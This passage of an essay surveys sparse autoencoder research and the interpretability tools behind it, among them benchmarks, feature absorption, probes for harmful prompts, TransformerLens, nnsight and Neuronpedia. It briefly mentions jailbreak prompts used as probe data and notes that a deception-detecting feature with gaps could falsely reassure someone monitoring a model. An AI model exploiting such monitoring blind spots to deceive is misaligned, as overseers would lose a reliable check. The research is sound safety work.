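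Reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, often did not predict its scores on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK ones but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and interpretability scores generally improved, but most designs got worse at keeping concepts separate. Simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

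A year later, one of the benchmark's authors found serious faults in it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six measures in three ways. He scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, followed scores through training, and tested some of the measures on artificial data with known features. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation did badly:

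- With 50 features disabled, the perturbation score varied between seeds by 23 per cent of its average.
- With 500 disabled, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made an autoencoder worse.
- On the artificial data, he built an autoencoder with the right answers in it, and 11 of 35 trained ones beat it at spurious correlation removal.

Chanin advised researchers to stop using both. Matryoshka had scored best on five measures, including these two, so the evidence for its advantage now comes from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure. The most reliable measure was a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and whose scores varied by only about 0.2 per cent between seeds.

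Even the better measures often failed to distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Someone choosing between similar settings in SAELens therefore can't expect one run of the benchmark to identify the better setting.

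### Features that miss what they should detect

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues traced feature absorption to the sparsity penalty. Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature turns on in place of a general one.

Take the word "short", which starts with S. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word itself, both of length one and at right angles. The activation is $s + t$, and an autoencoder can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

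$$1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot t \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 \cdot (s + t)$$

The first uses two features with a total strength of 2, while the second uses one with a strength of 1 and so incurs a smaller penalty. SAELens's adjustment for the direction's length raises the second penalty to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), which is still less than 2. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the letter S, and a "starts with S" feature that turns off for "short".

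Chanin and colleagues used SAELens to confirm this on artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

They then found the same pattern in one of DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders. Feature 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it did not respond to "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", responded instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the letter S as feature 6510's, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. Setting feature 1085 to zero badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that represented the letter, setting the feature to zero no longer had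 a significant effect.

To measure how often absorption happened, they looked for words where a linear probe recognised the first letter, none of the main features for that letter activated, and one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They divided the number of these cases by the number of words the probe classified correctly. This rate is probably too low because it excludes cases where the main feature activates weakly or several features share the absorption.

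The study found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders it tested. It plotted the rates by layer, sparsity and letter rather than giving one overall figure. Rates were higher in wider and sparser autoencoders, and much higher for some letters than for others. In Karvonen and colleagues' later comparison, absorption increased with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka.

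Absorption occurred both in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which DeepMind had trained with its own software, and in those that Chanin and colleagues trained with SAELens on Qwen and Llama models, so a bug in SAELens cannot explain these results. The cause is the objective that the autoencoder is trained to minimise.

It makes Neuronpedia's pages easier to misread. A visitor who sees a long list of words starting with S has no reason to suspect that "short" is missing, though typing it in would reveal the gap. This could matter a great deal for safety. If a feature seems to detect deception but misses an arbitrary subset of cases, someone using it to monitor a model would be falsely reassured.

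### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoders could help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (additions meant to trick a model into complying). They tested on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking for synonyms for the key words in a harmful request.

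The baseline was a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The competing probes used only a few autoencoder features. The team had expected the competing probes to do well on new kinds of prompts, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, a probe did well on prompts similar to those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. The team fine-tuned the autoencoders on chat data in case they lacked the right features, which closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also did significantly worse on new prompts than one on the original activations, so the autoencoder was evidently discarding relevant information.

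DeepMind had invested heavily in autoencoders and had little reason to want this result. The autoencoders again came from its own software, so the failure does not reflect on the quality of SAELens, but it does reduce the value of any autoencoder library for this job. The result does not undermine TransformerLens, because a linear probe also needs activations.

Other researchers got similar results, which makes it less likely that the one task was just a poor choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested probing with scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels and changes in the type of text. Autoencoders sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they had wanted autoencoders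 to win and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

These results helped persuade DeepMind's team to do less basic research on autoencoders. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but still recommended them for exploring mysterious behaviour in models.

### Discovery, and the evidence from 2026

The main reply to these results is that the experiments test the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. A 2025 paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, points out that the researcher in a probing experiment already knows the concept and can supply labelled examples. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. An auditor could use one to find an unexpected attribute that biases a model's decisions, and a medical researcher could use one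 to find an unknown predictor of illness.

DeepMind's experiment somewhat supports this. Its autoencoder probes revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team corrected the data. The correction helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental differences, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

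But autoencoders also need to be compared with other methods when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and Engels could find spurious patterns and poor data with simpler methods, and Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found theirs without autoencoders, given more time. The reply shows that the negative results don't settle whether autoencoders are useful for discovery. It would be more convincing with evidence that autoencoders find things other methods miss, or find them much faster.

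*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) posed a more fundamental challenge by training autoencoders with parts fixed at, or kept close to, random values. If the standard tests reward an autoencoder for learning real features, these should do much worse than normal ones. The partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing facts with RAVEL.

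These autoencoders were only partly random, because the researchers always let some parts learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Even so, a direction that started at right angles to a real concept could turn until its similarity to that concept was 0.6. The experiment shows that high scores do not prove an autoencoder has found a model's real features, but it does not show that trained features are random.

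Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in only 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

Chanin's artificial data gave a more favourable result. When he matched the learned directions with the true ones, nearly all his trained autoencoders had average similarities between 0.56 and 0.79. Sparse probing scores also tended to rise with this similarity, so at least one standard test gives some indication of how well an autoencoder has recovered the true directions. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a learned direction with a similarity of 0.7 to the true one counts towards Chanin's average but would fail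 a threshold of 0.8.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a normal language model and on a copy with random weights. Those trained on the normal model scored only slightly higher for automated interpretability but much higher for sparse probing. Readable labels are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. This is a problem for Neuronpedia, where labels are often the first thing a visitor sees.

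### Did the tools keep research on small models?

Critics could also argue that convenient tools narrowed the field's focus. Nanda's demonstrations used GPT-2 small, Bloom trained autoencoders for it, and Neuronpedia displayed them. Each new resource made it easier to study the same 2019 model, but results from it might not apply to the models people use now.

Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability papers study each model each year, so we can't tell how concentrated the research was on a few models or whether it became more so. The experiments above are a small, unrepresentative sample, but they show which language models researchers chose when they tested autoencoders.

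| Experiment | Models for which the researchers trained autoencoders | Models with ready-made autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | Pythia 160M and 1B, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
| Absorption | Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Harmful requests | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Random baselines | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | None |
| Audit of SAEBench | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B and others |

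Four of the five experiments used Gemma 2 2B and none relied on GPT-2 small, which suggests that the newer model had become the default. Gemma 2 2B was about two years old when the 2026 papers appeared. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own autoencoders and could have chosen another model, but they followed an earlier paper's choice. Using the same model makes results easier to compare, so researchers have a good reason to concentrate somewhat on one model, whatever software they use.

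The choice of model can change the conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their tests on Pythia 160M, a model from EleutherAI that is similar in size to GPT-2 small. Reconstruction results were consistent with those for Gemma 2 2B, but four other measures showed substantially different patterns. Matryoshka lost its advantage at removing spurious correlations, so someone who had studied only the small model might have dismissed a promising design. The researchers thought the smaller model probably had weaker representations of concepts such as professions. The faults in the spurious correlation measure could also partly explain the lost advantage.

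Other results held up better on larger models. The main effects of autoencoder size were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and absorption occurred in models from three developers. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their random baselines on Llama 3 8B. However, these replications only cover models of up to 9 billion parameters, which is still small compared with the leading models.

Scarce computing power could explain the preference for small models even if the tools had no influence. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train one autoencoder on an A100, a graphics card built for data centres. They compared three main designs, each in a normal version and three partly random ones, at five levels of sparsity. If they trained every combination, they needed 60 runs and about 720 hours, or a month on one card, for a single layer.

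The absorption study provides the best evidence for this explanation. Chanin and colleagues studied a model with two billion parameters when they could use DeepMind's ready-made autoencoders. When they had to train their own, they used models with half a billion and one billion parameters, and only the first eight layers of each. They wrote that limited computing power restricted how many autoencoders they could train. They had the same software throughout, so it is unlikely to explain the difference in scale.

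This does not completely rule out the tools as a cause. TransformerLens was slow to add new models, so a researcher with enough computing power might still have chosen an older one to avoid writing the missing code. DeepMind could study larger models, but it had both more computing power and its own software, so its example can't separate the two causes.

The release of TransformerLens 3.0 in April 2026 should make a better test possible, because it suddenly gave researchers access to many more models without giving them more computing power. If software was the main constraint, small teams should have started studying a wider range of models soon afterwards. If they kept to small models, computing power was probably the larger obstacle.

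## Why individuals built these tools, compared with what organisations built

Laboratories, universities and a government institute also wrote research software in these years. Most of what they released came after TransformerLens. Anthropic built Garcon earlier but never released it.

| Tool | First public appearance | Could outsiders run it? | Who paid or employed the builders | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
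| Garcon | December 2021, as a description | No | Anthropic | Sends hooks to a server that holds the model |
| Neuron-explanation code | May 2023 | Yes | OpenAI | A language model labels neurons |
| nnsight | October 2023 | Yes | Northeastern University, with grants | Records an experiment, then runs it locally or on a remote server |
| Transformer Debugger | March 2024 | Yes | OpenAI | Traces circuits in small models without new code |
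| pyvene | March 2024 | Yes | Mainly Stanford University | Describes each change to a model in a configuration |
| Inspect | April or May 2024 | Yes | UK government | Tests a model's behaviour, not its internals |
| EleutherAI's autoencoder code | 2024 | Yes | EleutherAI | Trains one kind of autoencoder and stores no activations |

### What the organisations built

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described a tool for models too large for one computer. A researcher started a server that spread the model over several graphics processors, then connected to it from a notebook. To read or change an activation, the researcher attached a short function to a named "probe point". Garcon sent the function to the server, so large activations could stay there. For example, a function that finds the ten tokens that activate each neuron most strongly across millions of texts can keep a running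 top ten on the server and return only the final list. The team thought returning every activation would be orders of magnitude slower.

By the end of 2021, Anthropic used Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work. It published a description of Garcon and invited outsiders to get in touch, but did not release the tool. It did share the code for PySvelte, a tool for interactive diagrams, through a link on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

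OpenAI shared more, putting its neuron-explanation code on GitHub on 9 May 2023, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. It announced a more ambitious tool on 12 March 2024 in *Transformer Debugger* (2024). Mossing, Bills and colleagues designed the debugger so that people could explore a small model before writing any code. When a user asks why the model wrote one token and not another, the debugger finds the neurons, attention heads and autoencoder features that contributed most, shows automatic labels for them and traces the connections between them. According to InfoQ (2024), it came with simple code for running GPT-2 models and with the texts that most strongly activated each part.

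*pyvene*, built at Stanford by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), replaces the researcher's hook functions with a configuration that lists the layer, the component and the kind of change. Other researchers can download the configuration and run the same experiment. pyvene also works on recurrent networks, which use the same component repeatedly as they read a text. An ordinary hook would run every time, so pyvene counts the steps and makes the change only at the chosen one. Wu and colleagues used about 20 lines of code to reproduce a well-known study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, but they acknowledged that supporting complicated experiments made the library less efficient.

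EleutherAI's autoencoder library offers few options. It trains only TopK autoencoders, following a recipe OpenAI published in 2024, and computes activations during training instead of saving them. Saving a billion tokens of activations from one layer of Llama 3 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, would take about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number. But without saved activations, users have to run the language model again for every new setting. EleutherAI presents computing activations during training as a difference from SAELens, but SAELens saves activations to disk only if the user asks.

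Inspect, from what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is good evidence that organisations do build shared research software. It gives a model questions or tasks and scores the results, so it could not have replaced any of the three independent tools. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) announced Inspect's release under an open licence on 10 May 2024, while AISI's list of posts gives 21 April. The institute employed J.J. Allaire to lead the work, and Allaire's *Case Study* (2024) notes that he had already worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular open-source projects. AISI quotes METR, an outside organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, calling Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations, and Allaire says hundreds of users have contributed to it.

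### Could nnsight have replaced TransformerLens?

David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University built nnsight, whose code repository dates from 20 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues wanted to separate describing an experiment from running the model (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). The code below, adapted from their example, changes three neurons in layer 16 of a Llama model.

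```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

Python normally runs each line as it reaches it, but in the 2024 design, nnsight first records the lines inside the `with` block as an intervention graph, a list of operations and the values that pass between them. Some connections carry values from the model into the researcher's calculation, and others carry the results back. When the block ends, nnsight combines this graph with the model's calculation and runs them together. With these three neurons set to 10, the model reverses the meaning of its answer, writing, for example, "lie" instead of "truth".

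The combined graph can't contain a loop. In a single run, a researcher can use layer 5's value to change layer 8, but not the reverse, because layer 8's value already depends on layer 5.

Because the graph is data, nnsight can send it to another computer. With `remote=True` it goes to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service that keeps large models loaded and returns only the values the researcher chose to save. This is most useful for models that few universities can run. At two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which would require at least eleven 80-gigabyte graphics cards. In the team's tests, remote runs became faster than local ones once models reached around three billion parameters.

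Many researchers can share one copy of a model on NDIF, because each graph affects only its own run. Garcon accepted any Python code, which is reasonable among colleagues but unsafe on a server open to strangers. (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues add that every Garcon user needed a separate copy of the model. Elhage and colleagues, however, described several people sharing a server.)

From its first release, nnsight could do much of what TransformerLens did for experiments on one machine. It gives access to the inputs and outputs of every module in a PyTorch model. These include the residual stream, the MLPs, and the output of a single attention head, which is a slice of the input to the attention layer's final matrix. Attention weights were harder to get because they exist only partway through a module's calculation. According to nnsight's PyPI page, the current version can also access values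 inside a module.

nnsight left more for the user to do. It kept each model's original names, so a script for Llama needed changes before it would run on GPT-2, and it did not fold or centre the weights. But it worked with new models immediately, while TransformerLens users had to wait for someone to rewrite them.

Speed would not have determined whether researchers chose TransformerLens or nnsight. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, activation patching took 0.33 seconds in TransformerLens and 0.34 in nnsight. Loading the model took 20.6 seconds in TransformerLens and 6.0 in nnsight, probably because TransformerLens converts the weights. On GPT-2 XL, patching took 0.21 seconds in TransformerLens and 0.07 in nnsight.

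From October 2023, a competent programmer could have used nnsight for most TransformerLens experiments. But TransformerLens had appeared fourteen months earlier, and at least five of the eight works in its gallery were public by May 2023, before nnsight was available. A possible alternative for those works was baukit, a set of utilities that Bau released in 2022 for reading and editing activations. Wu and colleagues thought that baukit and similar libraries required sophisticated knowledge and a lot of code for complicated experiments, so it was only a partial substitute.

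Bau's lab would probably have built nnsight even if Nanda had never written TransformerLens, since the lab had already produced baukit. If so, TransformerLens's main contribution as software was to make this kind of research convenient about a year earlier.

SAELens had substitutes sooner. EleutherAI's library appeared the same year, and researchers were also using the dictionary-learning library. The closest match for Neuronpedia was the Transformer Debugger, which displayed much of the same information about GPT-2 small. But users had to install it and couldn't send colleagues a public link to a feature. None of the organisations in the table ran a public catalogue of features for many models.

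### Who pays for nnsight

nnsight has had far more money behind it than TransformerLens. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, announced $9 million for NDIF, and said that such access to the internals of the largest models was then unavailable in academia. HigherGov, a website that tracks US government awards, lists a four-year agreement from May 2024. It shows that NSF has raised the amount committed from $1,609,400 to $6,191,643, presumably because it releases the total in stages. According to NDIF, the computing comes from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois.

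The $9 million from the NSF is about 87 times the $103,000 in known grants for maintaining TransformerLens, but it also pays for a national service, its staff and training for students. The difference in cost between the two libraries is therefore smaller than the difference in funding.

But nnsight's code was public more than six months before the NSF award, so NSF did not pay for its initial development. Open Philanthropy was already supporting Bau's laboratory by then. Its *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records a grant of $116,072 for a postdoctoral researcher in September 2023 and lists an earlier grant of $562,128 over two years. The two grants total nearly ten times the $70,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Nanda. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also thank Manifund's regrantors for supporting one of their twenty authors. The same small group of funders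 therefore helped pay for both kinds of tool.

### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation is that the builders needed the tools themselves. Nanda had used Garcon at Anthropic, lost access to it when he left, and became "extremely frustrated" with the public alternatives, according to his note in the TransformerLens documentation. He also wanted to help people who had never worked at a company with good infrastructure. Bloom wrote his training library because he needed one to answer his questions about autoencoders.

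Need doesn't explain why Lin built Neuronpedia. He was a software engineer who built a website for other people's research, and its first version was a game. It became useful to researchers after Bloom, who did need it, told him what to build. Need also doesn't distinguish individuals from organisations, since Anthropic's team needed Garcon as much as Nanda needed TransformerLens. But once the team had Garcon, no one there needed a public version.

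The second explanation is that laboratories built their tools around private models and systems. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their code was "very tied to the particular details of our model code and our infrastructure". Garcon was about 1,000 lines long, but it relied on software that Anthropic already had for running models across many processors, and outsiders could not have used it without that software. Nanda had to supply the missing part, an implementation of public models with named places to attach hooks.

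OpenAI's debugger, released nineteen months after Nanda started TransformerLens, shows that a laboratory could publish a tool outsiders could use. Its team built it to study small models, and the released code worked with GPT-2, which anyone could download. Anthropic didn't simply publish Garcon because of its private systems, but a laboratory could still have written a separate public library in 2022. The most likely reason none did is that their researchers had more pressing work.

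Academic career incentives are a third possible explanation. A university researcher gets more credit for a new paper than for answering bug reports, and papers often don't cite the software they use. Wu and colleagues complained that many existing libraries each belonged to a single project and were "hard to maintain and share", which is what we would expect if researchers moved on after publishing. McDougall's comment on Manifund partly supports this explanation, because he called maintaining such libraries "neglected and difficult".

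But he was writing about TransformerLens, where contributions had piled up for months while its creator and other researchers pursued their own projects. Independent researchers therefore neglected maintenance for much the same reason. The university project nnsight has continued to release new versions, and nnsight and pyvene each gave their builders a paper to publish. Academic incentives may explain why many university tools were short-lived, but they don't explain well why individuals did better.

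Laboratories also have trouble keeping people on a tool. William Saunders managed the team of four whose work led to the Transformer Debugger. He resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024, less than four weeks before the tool's release.

Fourth, small grants came quickly and let researchers change direction. The best evidence is Bloom, who needed only his donors' agreement to move from reinforcement learning to sparse autoencoders. A researcher contracted to deliver particular results might have had to finish the original project first.

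A university grant could be just as flexible, however. Open Philanthropy gave Bau money for "research on interpreting large language models", which was broad enough to cover nnsight, just as its grant for Nanda's research could cover TransformerLens. This breadth may have mattered more than the size of the grant or the type of recipient. Small grants also have to be renewed often. By February 2024, Lin was paying for Neuronpedia himself, while Bau's team was in the middle of a two-year grant.

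The last explanation is that small models made the work affordable, as Bloom's estimate of ten dollars for a training run suggests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open model in each. In 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023, that model scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25 per cent. Someone with one graphics card could therefore build a tool for the models that most of the field was studying.

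The low cost of working with small models helps explain which tools individuals built. Nanda and Bloom started with models that ran on a single graphics card, whereas Anthropic designed Garcon for models that did not fit on one machine, and Northeastern built NDIF for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Neuronpedia later offered models with tens of billions of parameters, but by then Lin had an organisation and larger grants. Low cost doesn't explain why laboratories and universities left the small-model tools to individuals, because small models were equally cheap for those organisations.

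Nanda and Bloom could start because they needed the tools and could afford to build them, and there was something left to build because the laboratories kept their own systems private. Flexible grants helped Bloom in particular. Academic incentives are the explanation with the weakest evidence, because that evidence fits the independent tools almost as well as the university ones.

### The economics of building and sharing

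Von Hippel and von Krogh (2003), in *Open Source Software and the “Private-Collective” Innovation Model*, give a more general account of why people write software for themselves and then give it away. They argue that open-source software combines two standard economic models. In the private investment model, innovators expect to profit, and patents or copyright stop others from copying them. In the collective action model, people cooperate to produce something that the market fails to supply, such as a lighthouse. Open-source users invest their own resources in solving their own problems, as in the private investment model, and then share the solution freely, as in the collective action model. Writing the program also brings benefits, such as learning and reputation, that people who only download it miss.

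A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this applies. Let $b$ be what a builder gains from using the tool and $c$ the cost of writing it. Let $s$ be the builder's gain from sharing it, perhaps through bug reports and reputation, and $r$ the cost of making it ready for other people. Then

$$\text{build for own use if } b > c, \qquad \text{share if } s > r$$

Suppose a tool takes three weeks to write and saves its builder five, so both an independent researcher and a laboratory would write it. Sharing it would bring either of them a benefit worth one week. The independent researcher works on public models and can prepare the code for release in a day, so they share it. The laboratory would need eight weeks to separate the code from its private systems, so it doesn't. If a hundred outsiders would each save a week, the laboratory's release would save a hundred weeks for eight weeks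 of work, but almost none of that saving would go to the laboratory.

The model makes three predictions here:

- The first version should come from someone who wants to use it. This is right for TransformerLens and SAELens and wrong for Neuronpedia.
- Builders should share early when they work on public models. Nanda and Bloom did, and so did the teams behind nnsight and pyvene, so the prediction is about public models and not about individuals.
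- Maintenance should suffer once the builder's own need declines. Nanda and Bloom both moved to organisations, and other people had to take over their libraries with help from donors.

Lin's case shows a weakness in von Hippel and von Krogh's theory. He spent weeks on Neuronpedia before anyone paid him, although he did not need it for research. He may have enjoyed the work or hoped to build a reputation, and the theory counts both as private benefits. But if any motive can count as a private benefit, the theory can explain almost any free software after the fact. It is more useful for predicting when people will stop maintaining software.

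A grant can pay for sharing a tool or for maintaining it after its builder has moved on, which the builder has least reason to fund. Nanda's donation to Meyer paid for this kind of maintenance.

### Failures and laboratory training

The three independent tools are in this comparison because they succeeded. The grant records don't show how many others failed, so any claim about success rates is unreliable. Suppose sixty individuals and six organisations tried to build a tool, and three of each succeeded. Both groups would have produced three tools, but the success rate would be 5 per cent for individuals and 50 per cent for organisations, a difference that would matter to a funder choosing between two new applicants.

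The list of organisations' tools has gaps too. We know about Garcon only because Anthropic described it, and other laboratories may have had similar tools that they never mentioned. Three examples are still enough to establish the narrower claim that individuals on small grants can build tools that much of a field uses.

The second objection is that these individuals were not really outsiders. Nanda is the second author listed on the Garcon description. He had also worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, who led the research that Garcon supported, and he credits Olah and Nelson Elhage with showing him the value of such tools. Bloom had mentors from Google DeepMind. Lin used OpenAI's data and code and lists Saunders, then at OpenAI, as an informal adviser.

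For TransformerLens this objection is largely right. Nanda knew from daily use which functions researchers needed, while a beginner would have had to find out by trial and error. Anthropic had published the design in December 2021, so other people could have copied it, but it was Nanda, one of its authors, who did so eight months later. TransformerLens is therefore good evidence of what a researcher can do after leaving a laboratory, but much weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do with the same grant.

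The objection is weaker for Lin, who had been an engineer at Apple and had no interpretability training that we know of. Both he and OpenAI also benefited from their contact. Less than a year after he started with OpenAI's public code, Mossing and colleagues thanked him for helping to design the part of the Transformer Debugger that simulates explanations.

Training at a laboratory can't fully explain why individuals built these tools, because the people with the most training stayed at the laboratories. Nanda had no reason to write TransformerLens while he was at Anthropic. He needed both laboratory experience and a reason to work without Garcon.

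### The pattern in 2026

Organisations now release far more than they did in 2022. Anthropic published code for circuit tracing, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, and DeepMind released two large sets of autoencoders. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was making more of its research software public, building on Inspect. These organisations seem to have found that sharing now benefits them more or has fewer drawbacks. Several of their releases worked on open models from the start, which left less private code to remove.

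Individuals still did important work. Two software engineers, Meyer and Larson, produced TransformerLens 3.0, and Neuronpedia's small team took methods that Anthropic had developed, adapted them to open models and put them online. In 2022 an individual rebuilt a tool that a laboratory kept private, but in 2026 individuals usually contribute by making a laboratory's published method easier to use.

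The distinction between individuals and organisations has also become less clear. SAELens and Neuronpedia both belong to Decode Research. Inspect began in government, but AISI now describes Allaire as Inspect's creator and a founder at Meridian Labs.

AI systems that write code have made tools easier for everyone to build. In March 2025 Lin gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a single prompt, and it built a small steering app from Neuronpedia's components without any corrections. He chose the example to advertise the newly open-sourced code, so it is not a fair test of how often this works. Since then, nnsight's developers have published instructions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on using their library. Larson hopes eventually to automate the adapters that connect TransformerLens to new models.

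Coding agents could make shared libraries less important. If an agent can write the hooks for one model in a few minutes, a researcher has less reason to learn TransformerLens, and a laboratory can more easily separate its code from its private systems. Individuals would then lose part of the advantage they had in 2022, when they could share code much more easily than a laboratory could.

Agents have not made hosting and checking tools easier to the same extent as writing them. An agent can write Neuronpedia's code, but someone still has to pay for its servers and the computing behind its feature pages. Code can also run and still give wrong activations, as TransformerLens's first attempt at an ERNIE adapter did. A researcher who has an agent write a quick private script may not compare the script's outputs with the original model's, whereas the maintainers of a shared library can make that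 comparison once for all its users.
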